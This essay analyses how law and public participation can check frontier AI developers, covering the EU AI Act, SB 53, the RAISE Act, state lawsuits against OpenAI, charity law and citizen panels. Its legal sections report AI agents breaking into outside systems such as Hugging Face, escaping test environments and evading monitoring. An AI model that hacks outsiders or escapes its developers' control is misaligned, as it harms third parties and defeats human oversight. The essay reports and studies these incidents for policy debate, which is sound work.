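The Commission appears to have started with the first step. Its AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organizations, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents.

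One probable reason is that the act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's break-in happened during testing, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) notes that the models involved included GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. The Commission, however, treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run in its July 2025 guidelines, and expects developers to manage serious risks from then on. If the exemption applies, the Commission could take a model off the European market but could do little about tests in which the model's agents attack other people's computers.

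Under the act, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk, and companies that build on a model can file a complaint about its developer. Both routes concern risks and breaches of the act, so neither would help a European who simply thinks OpenAI should work on something else.

### California's and New York's statutes

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover roughly the same companies as the Illinois law. Like that law, they mainly require a company to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but neither requires an outside audit.

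| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the models | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, register with the state |
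| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
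| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No | No |

Legislators in both states first passed stronger bills. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a 2024 bill with a similar prohibition. Elected officials therefore considered letting the state keep a dangerous model off the market and decided against it. Opponents of those bills can fairly describe this as democracy at work. Supporters might reply that the industry lobbied hard, but elected governors still made the decisions, and voters can hold those decisions against them.

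SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and lawyers could argue about whether SB 53 covered it. When California sued OpenAI, it relied on older, more general laws.

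### Congress and the fight over state laws

The United States has no comparable federal statute, and some politicians want to stop the states from filling the gap. A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed. Thirty-six state attorneys general had opposed it in a letter to Congress, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states could keep enforcing theirs during the court challenges.

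By mid-November 2026, Congress had still not regulated AI. Democrats had just won control of Congress after stressing the need for regulation, and Trump had expressed some openness to more guardrails, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. But he can veto any bill they pass, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

People who want more outside scrutiny have reason to both hope for and be wary of a federal law. A strict statute could bind developers across the country, but a weak one with a preemption clause could replace the duties in California, New York and Illinois with less demanding requirements.

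### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable. It says OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of violating its internal policies.

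The first of the state's two claims uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested models, and that its agents entered other organizations' systems without permission. A judge can decide much of this claim by comparing what OpenAI said about its monitoring and test environments with what its staff did, without settling any scientific dispute about the future of AI.

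The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers conduct that unreasonably harms a whole community, such as a factory fouling the air. California argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who depends on the internet, and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. Several California cities and counties used it to sue lead paint makers and eventually settled for $305 million. But in 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids because it did not want to extend the law to the sale of lawful products. California's case against OpenAI looks closer to a traditional nuisance case, since it concerns what the company did on its own computers and what escaped from them.

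California is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender of any profits from the misconduct, and civil penalties, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Engadget reports that the injunctions would require OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments.

The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations by two defendants would cost $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far larger. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million in another California case because the courts counted each of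 its deceptive communications about pelvic mesh. The injunctions probably matter more here, because a fine of any size would not change the test environment.

OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Broadband Breakfast, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic found four cases of unauthorized access by its own models. But another company's failures don't show that OpenAI's testing was safe, and the state can sue Anthropic later.

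The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal records and question employees under oath. Outsiders could learn more from this than from a verdict, though judges often let companies keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the process early.

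No court has ruled on the state's allegations. Even a complete victory for the state would only affect how OpenAI tests its models. The complaint praises AI's potential for scientific breakthroughs and economic growth, and it asks for safer development rather than a different goal.

### Why a critic usually can't sue

Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio thinks OpenAI should not build an automated AI researcher and wants a judge to hear her reasons. She would first have to show standing, the right to bring a particular case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff in federal court needs an actual or imminent injury of her own, caused by the defendant, that a ruling in her favor would probably remedy. A strong objection to a company's plans does not count as an injury, and a risk she shares with everyone else usually doesn't either. If the harm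 depends on a chain of future events, the court is likely to call it speculative.

State courts set their own rules, but the laws that California is using contain similar barriers. Since a 2004 ballot measure, a private person suing under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. A private person suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a special harm that the rest of the public did not. Hugging Face could probably meet these tests. But its lawsuit would be about the break-in and would give the teacher no chance to object to the 2028 target.

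An attorney general can sue without having suffered a personal injury. In its own case against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's Office cites its legal authority to sue in the public interest. This arrangement protects companies from lawsuits by everyone who dislikes their plans. It also makes people who can't sue, such as the teacher, depend on one elected official, who doesn't have to reply to their letters.

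On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. HeadTopics reports their claim that the threat from advancing AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. An organization can use such a diversion to show an injury. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court held that an organization can qualify by spending staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, provided it didn't spend the time on the lawsuit itself. Suing in state court was sensible because the federal Supreme Court was stricter in 2024, holding that a group can't create standing by spending money to oppose something.

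Even if the nonprofits had standing, they might not get a ruling on their claims. California judges can decline an unfair competition case if it would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether to freeze the AI industry is surely one.

### Suits that would reach development itself

Several plaintiffs want courts to control which models companies develop. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users. On September 28 he asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any new AI models "without independent third-party guardrails and approval" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). If granted, the injunction would impose the kind of compulsory reviewer that Rosenbacke and colleagues hope to create by contract.

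Uthmeier based the motion partly on OpenAI's own statements. Days earlier, Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep control of them. Florida is in effect asking for someone other than OpenAI to judge whether it has made that case. Uthmeier argues in the motion that tech leaders want the government to "tie them to the mast" and that he is happy to do so.

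The motion is stronger as rhetoric than as a remedy, because "any" model would include small ones that endanger nobody, and the court would have to decide who is competent to approve them. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models at about this time, but Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* reports that it announced the pause on the Friday before Uthmeier filed. The pause therefore can't be credited to the motion, which was still pending in mid-November.

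In October eight other states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their complaints are mostly about ChatGPT coaching users to harm themselves or others, but according to Hindustan Times they also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. The order would directly affect the automated AI researcher, which is supposed to help build its successors. Because there is no accepted way to ensure alignment, and no agreement on whose values count, the order might amount to a ban.

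The nonprofits go further than any of the states. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that their complaint calls unlawful. Two of these, recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence, concern the aim of the research. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack outsiders' computers or can escape their developers' control. In CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, objects that the companies are "handing over AI research and development to AI itself". Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable Education Fund wants a freeze to last until "the American people have a say and a stake" in AI's future, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. His objection is democratic, but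 California law gives him no way to sue for a say, so the nonprofits have to frame it as a claim about unfair business practices.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own forecasts as its main evidence. For years executives have drawn attention to their work by describing how powerful and dangerous it might become, and the plaintiffs now quote those forecasts as admissions. Some are poor evidence, such as Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", which dates from 2015, before OpenAI had a product. In its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. That statement is much better evidence, because companies word such documents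 carefully, knowing that investors can sue over false statements.

A lawsuit of this kind may also make executives less candid. If any public warning can be used as evidence in court, their lawyers will advise them to stop giving warnings, and outsiders will lose some of the little information they have.

### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

Public officials have changed a developer's plans most clearly through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and charitable assets must serve the charity's stated purpose. State attorneys general enforce this duty because a charity has no owners who could sue. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it. In May 2025, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's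 control.

The officials kept up the pressure. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes a letter in which Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, reminded OpenAI's board that its plan was "subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission. When they let the restructuring proceed in October 2025, they required the nonprofit to keep its power over the company's directors and attached other conditions:

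- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require changes to a model, or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to its governance.

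The committee has real authority to stop a release, but its members sit within OpenAI's own structure and its authority doesn't cover training. An attorney general who thinks that OpenAI has broken its commitments can go to court, but outsiders can again only ask for action. Public Citizen had been asking since the beginning of 2024, and in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* it used evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit to urge Bonta to investigate. The result can't be credited to its letters alone, since other groups and former employees also campaigned. Still, outsiders objected to a company's plan, an official with power took up the matter, and the plan changed.

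Musk tried to enforce the mission himself. He had helped found OpenAI and given it about $38 million, and he argued that its leaders had betrayed the purpose of his gifts. His donations gave him an argument for standing that the teacher in Ohio lacks. In March 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case proceeded. After a trial in the spring of 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Getting that far took a very rich donor more than two years. Musk also owned a competitor, which made it easy for OpenAI to question his motives.

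Charity law concerns an organization's purpose, so an attorney general could in principle ask whether automating AI research by 2028 serves humanity, a question no safety statute provides for. In practice, courts give directors wide discretion over how to pursue a mission, and OpenAI's mission presupposes that someone will build AGI. This approach also works only for OpenAI, since Google and Meta have no charitable parent and Anthropic's trust is not a charity.

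### Investigations

Investigators can demand answers before anyone has proved a violation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. These demands work much like subpoenas. The agency usually keeps what it receives confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the investigation ends in a lawsuit or settlement.

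Legislators work more openly but have less power over the result. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in in September, Axios reported. A congressional committee can subpoena records and question executives in public, but it can't order a company to change anything. Its questions don't have to concern a violation of the law, so it can ask some that a prosecutor would have trouble getting past a judge. For example, a senator could ask Altman why OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, who would benefit, and what the company would do if the public said no.

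The 2023 hearing with Altman doesn't inspire much confidence, but a hearing lets people outside the company choose the questions, and lying to Congress is a crime.

### Slow, inexpert, dependent and partisan

Critics of public authority say that the law is too slow for AI. The lead paint case began in 2000 and ended in 2019. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only five years later. By then, ChatGPT had come out and OpenAI had replaced its underlying model many times. Florida's request for a temporary injunction, which is supposed to be the quick route, was still pending after more than six weeks. California sued within four months of the break-in, which is fast for a government, but OpenAI had already shut down, repaired and restarted the service involved.

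Deadlines written into law, such as New York's requirement to report an incident within 72 hours, help with this because they don't depend on a new case each time. The objection is most serious for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, where a legislature would have to act in advance or delegate the power to someone who can.

Governments also lack experts, but they can hire or borrow them. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint outside evaluators, and an American judge can appoint a technical expert. METR or Apollo could evaluate models for a public body roughly as they now do for OpenAI, but with a legal right to the evidence, though qualified reviewers would still be in short supply.

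A government's financial dependence on the industry is harder to fix. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A legislator who votes to slow these companies may also be voting to cut school funding or raise taxes. Attorney General Bonta sued despite the state's dependence, but Californians elect him separately and he doesn't have to balance the budget, so his independence is weak evidence of how the legislature would behave.

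Territorial limits weaken every institution discussed here. Florida's consumer law provides for injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware doubts that an order would bind OpenAI beyond it. The Commission could remove a model from the European market while the developer went on using it in San Francisco. Victims abroad have even less control. OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK, but an Australian parliamentary committee can't compel an executive in California to appear. Foreign governments can go to court, as British Columbia did over a mass shooting. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. That suit seeks redress for past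 harm and gives the province no say in what OpenAI trains next.

The most troubling objection is that politicians may use power over AI companies for their own ends. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, notes that the US Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators saw the label as political retaliation. The essay also mentions Gabon, where the authorities suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. A government with the power to license AI research could reward developers that build what it wants for policing or war.

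Anthropic could challenge the Defense Department in court, so dividing power among several public bodies offers some protection. A law that applies to every developer above a published threshold also helps, because it leaves officials less room to pick a target. A lawsuit against one company is more open to suspicion, and both Bonta and Uthmeier are politicians who gain from publicity. But Bonta is a Democrat and Uthmeier a Republican, and they have sued the same company over overlapping concerns, so partisanship alone doesn't explain these cases.

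### Power over research priorities

Most of these powers apply to companies' conduct and to harm. The Commission can act on a risky model, SB 53 and the RAISE Act punish a company that breaks its own safety plan or hides an incident, and California's suit is about careless testing and misleading promises. In the suits that would go further, plaintiffs ask judges to extend laws about business practices to a question they were not written to address.

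Legislatures can prohibit a system even if it works well. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behavior and then treats them badly in unrelated areas of life. A more accurate scoring system would still be illegal, because European legislators objected to the goal. The ban covers the sale and use of such systems but not research. A legislature could go further and write a similar rule against training a model to design its own successor without people in charge. It would need to define the banned training in terms that inspectors could verify, and accept that developers elsewhere might continue.

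Legislatures more often steer research by choosing what to fund. Since 1996 Congress has prohibited federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, though privately funded work remains legal in most states. Withholding money can steer scientists who depend on public grants, but OpenAI doesn't depend on them, so Congress can't redirect its research this way. Congress could pay other people to build what the companies neglect, such as systems for rare diseases or minority languages, but it would have to compete for chips and engineers with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

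## The view that the public and affected groups should be able to object

A retired teacher in Ohio who opposes building an automated AI researcher probably can't sue OpenAI, and Congress may not take up her objection for years. Supporters of public participation think she should be able to object in her own right. People who live beside a data center, or whose benefits depend on an automated decision, have to bear the consequences and often know things that neither the company nor an evaluator does.

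Supporters disagree about what form public involvement should take. Some want a company or a government to bring ordinary citizens together and ask for their advice. Others want organized groups to be able to oppose decisions they were not invited to discuss.

### Deliberation and contestation

Organizers of a deliberative forum usually choose participants by lottery, drawing dozens or hundreds of people who match the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The participants read briefing material, question experts, and talk in small groups, then vote or write recommendations. The organizers hope that people who have to give each other reasons will look beyond their own interests. An opinion poll, by contrast, records what people think before they have learned much about the subject.

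In contestation, a group such as a union or a residents' association objects to a decision, demands reasons, and takes the matter elsewhere if the answer is poor. Pettit compared citizens to authors and editors because they write policy indirectly, by voting, and edit it by challenging particular decisions afterward. He wanted someone impartial to have to consider their objections, but he did not want every objector to have a veto, since a government would then get nothing done.

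The contestatory version has an advantage when a harm is concentrated. Everyone has an interest in speaking their own language or being free from harassment, but a particular threat to that interest may affect only a minority. Cohen and Suzor draw on Pettit to argue that a majority may then fail to recognize the threat. A representative panel of 100 people might include two who had experienced it, while an association of the people affected would focus on it.

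The deliberative version can also let a company choose the question. Suppose OpenAI assembled 1,000 perfectly representative people and asked how its automated researcher should report to human supervisors. They could deliberate in good faith, and OpenAI could adopt every recommendation, without anyone having discussed whether to build the system. A participant who raised that issue, as the teacher from Ohio would, would be off topic. OpenAI would also decide which recommendations were feasible.

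Cohen and Suzor would keep deliberation but add other channels beside it. They think groups should be able to negotiate the rules as well as appeal against their application. In bodies that write technical standards, which industry has tended to dominate, outsiders should be able to compete for posts such as the chair and to publish dissenting opinions. Cohen and Suzor also expect some protest to happen outside official channels. One of their examples is the activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

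### What four companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, it recruited about 1,000 Americans roughly representative of the country's adults. They used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike and shows which statements win support across the groups. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a set of written principles, and used it to train an experimental model.

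About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. In tests, the experimental model did as well on language and math as one trained on Anthropic's principles, and it showed less social bias. Anthropic had chosen the subject (rules for a chatbot), supplied the opening statements and moderated the rest. The experimental model was for research, but in March 2024 the company added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

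In 2023 OpenAI offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to design experiments in democratic input, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The company suggested questions, such as how a model should discuss public figures or present disputed views, but said the answers would not bind it. It later formed its own team to continue the work. In 2025 that team asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses and compared their judgments with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The company then revised some passages of the Model Spec and declined other changes that participants favored.

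Meta's 2023 community forum on generative AI came closest to a standard deliberative design. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped run it, and 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed what guidance chatbots should offer and how humanlike they should be. Majorities accepted humanlike chatbots, and chatbots that draw on past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta treated the results as guidance for its AI work, but it is hard to trace any particular product decision to them. Because participants mostly endorsed what a chatbot company would want to do anyway, the forum did little to test Meta's willingness to follow their advice.

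Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, opened a six-week public consultation on September 14, 2026. It published a 37-page draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct", according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public, according to *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (Help Net Security, 2026). The company had not yet trained any model on the code, so changes were still easy to make when the comments arrived.

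Microsoft invited comments on the whole framework as well as on individual rules. It asked whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate and how the code should deal with several AI systems acting together. But Microsoft took acceleration for granted in the question it called perhaps the most important, which was how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, was more open on this point when Reuters asked him about efforts to pace development. He said it was a good time for everyone to "take a breath", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

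Microsoft planned to publish a revised code by the end of 2026 and use it for models from 2027 onward. Comparing the two versions will show what changed, but not why. Outsiders won't know whether a new sentence came from the public, an academic adviser or a company lawyer unless Microsoft also publishes the comments and its reasons for rejecting some of them.

All four companies asked how a model should behave, a reasonable question that sometimes produced useful answers. But people who thought a company should build something else, or build more slowly, had to say so on a form designed for another purpose.

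### Panels that companies don't run

An independent organizer can put the direction of AI on the agenda. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss what Europe should do about AI. No developer set their question, and they could discuss work, education and public services as well as safety. But the EU's negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel met too late to influence Europe's most important decision on AI.

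The Collective Intelligence Project has since run its own Global Dialogues, which continued through 2025. In each round, about 1,000 people in dozens of countries answer questions about AI and rate one another's answers. The project chooses the questions, but it is not a complete outsider because it worked with Anthropic earlier. Each round is closer to a careful survey than to an assembly, because participants don't spend several days together with experts.

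An independent panel prevents the developer from choosing the question, but there may be nobody at the company who plans to use the results, as there is when Anthropic consults the public itself. If a panel convened by a foreign ministry or a nonprofit recommends that OpenAI drop its 2028 target, OpenAI can ignore it. A government could address this by requiring developers to reply publicly to an assembly's recommendations. This would give participants much less than the power to stop development, but more power than any of them have had.

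### Power instead of progress

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organization that studies the power of technology companies, wants a more confrontational approach. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, it describes the conflict over AI as "a fight about power, not progress". It argues that asking whether ChatGPT is useful distracts people from asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

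AI Now's argument begins around 2012, when researchers found that they could improve models considerably by using more data and computing power. The largest technology companies had the most of both, so they benefited from the belief that bigger is better. Their money and presence at scientific conferences helped make building bigger models the standard approach. AI Now argues that talk of AGI makes this approach seem inevitable, which discourages people from asking who chose it. Its objection would stand even if the technology worked well, because people would still have no say in systems that affect their wages, benefits or schooling.

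Part of AI Now's 2025 report has held up poorly. It said that no profitable uses of AI were on the horizon and that the industry was a bubble. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Revenue isn't profit, but the companies clearly have customers. This weakens the report's prediction more than its main argument, since a company with that much revenue has more power than one about to collapse.

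AI Now is also too quick to separate power from progress. If a large model helps find a treatment for a disease, patients have a reason to want it, whoever owns it. People who value that progress may accept some concentration of power to get it, and a movement that tells them progress isn't the issue probably won't persuade them.

The report is more useful on leverage. AI Now Institute researchers look for places where AI companies depend on other people:

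- **Labor.** Workers can bargain over how employers use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI or count its output as a writer's work. The contract binds the studios, though, and OpenAI never had to negotiate.
- **Procurement.** AI companies want steady government contracts. Cohen and Suzor describe guidelines under which public agencies write commitments to public values into such contracts and monitor them. They also suggest letting public-interest groups enforce the contracts if an agency won't.
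- **Competition law.** AI Now cited the federal cases against Google and Meta as major wins. The results have since become more mixed: a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though he barred exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app, and Meta won its case in November 2025.
- **Local decisions.** Data centers need land, water, electricity and permits, and a town council can refuse some of these.

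### Residents and data centers

Google planned a large data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, during a long drought. Residents campaigned for years against the amount of groundwater it would use for cooling. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and told Google to take account of climate change. That September Google announced that it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design. AI Now credits community activism for the pause. The residents did change the company's plan, but they needed a court that could reverse the permit.

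Activists have had similar successes elsewhere. The Netherlands paused construction of very large data centers in 2022 after local opposition. In September 2025, after months of protest, Google withdrew a request to rezone farmland in Indianapolis just before the council was due to vote on it. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana consumer group, has called for a moratorium on building the largest kind of data center because of the cost to local communities. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025.

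These residents could take their objection to a local council or court whose decision the company needed and which could refuse the project. They could also show how much water or power the project would use. Many of them agreed across party lines, since people dislike higher electricity bills whatever their politics.

The same features limit what they can achieve. A council that rejects a data center usually has to give reasons about land, noise, water or traffic, so it can't easily refuse because it objects to the AI being trained there. The company can also build elsewhere, perhaps in a poorer place with fewer organized residents. In Memphis, xAI built a data center near historically Black neighborhoods that already had elevated rates of cancer and asthma, and a local group has fought its pollution. Enough refusals would raise costs and slow the whole industry, but nobody would have chosen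 the new pace, and the slowdown would affect careful and careless developers alike.

### Forty-three attempts to contest AI

Individual victories are weak evidence of what usually happens. Pi, Lichner and colleagues examined a wider range of disputes in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from earlier research and the press. This produced 87 candidates. They kept those in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable institution and took some action, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns. Three researchers coded the final 43 cases, compared their results, and used further evidence to settle disagreements over 12 of them.

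The challengers included individuals, public-interest groups, workers and sometimes regulators. Most of the institutions resisted, and Pi and colleagues sort the resistance into six types:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | An executive at an eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
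| Restrict who can challenge, or where | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an algorithm for exam grades "robust" |
| Withhold information | A data center developer in Missouri used nondisclosure agreements to stop elected officials from informing residents |
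| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon continued a contested practice while it appealed the fine |

Some of these responses may be justified, because a defendant is entitled to appeal and a company occasionally gets blamed for someone else's mistake. But challengers must spend time and money answering even a weak defense, and they usually have less of both than the company does.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected the outcomes. It helped if challengers could trace a tangible harm to a particular institution, if they formed a visible coalition, and if the institution had a cheap alternative. Challengers also needed a body that could enforce a decision, and they needed to present their case as part of a wider pattern. Strength in one factor did not make up for the lack of another, so a large coalition could still lose if it had no enforceable law behind it.

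The British exam case had most of these factors. After exams were canceled in 2020, an algorithm lowered many of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. Students could see exactly what they had lost and who was responsible, and the government could simply go back to the teachers' grades, which it did within days. At the other extreme, disabled people in Idaho challenged a formula that cut their Medicaid budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. They won a replacement in 2017, but the state still hadn't fully put it in place by 2026. Pi and colleagues conclude that challengers should plan for enforcement as a separate stage.

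In one of the clearest successes against a frontier developer, authors sued Anthropic for copying pirated books, and it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The authors sought compensation for harm that had already happened and that they could identify book by book, and copyright law allowed a court to award damages.

Critics of the 2028 target would face a situation closer to that of the failed campaigns. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the labs continued training. Google's employees had helped end Project Maven, but their later campaign against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, failed. According to Pi and colleagues, that contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services.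 They note that in both failures the harms lay in the future and the demands threatened something central to the institution.

OpenAI's automated researcher has the same two features, and challengers have no cheap alternative to offer the company. Pi and colleagues advise challengers in this position to spend less effort at first on demanding withdrawal and more on gathering evidence and winning procedural rights. That is sensible, but it takes years, and OpenAI's target date of March 2028 is close.

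The study can't show how often contestation works. It covers disputes that reached the press, a court or a database, so it leaves out people who complained privately and gave up, as well as companies that quietly fixed a problem. Most of the cases involve a school, police force, state agency or other organization that used an AI system, and relatively few involve developers deciding what to build.

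### Who counts as the public

The people who object may not represent anyone else. Residents with free evenings attend council meetings, and well-funded groups can hire lawyers. Companies make this worse when they choose whom to listen to. Cohen and Suzor cite research indicating that companies pay more attention to groups that represent major sources of revenue. Choosing participants by lottery deals with this better than an open invitation. But a group doesn't need to represent everybody if it only gets a hearing and a reasoned answer, though it would need a much stronger mandate to make the decision. Requiring groups to disclose their funding and membership would help a forum judge how much weight to give them.

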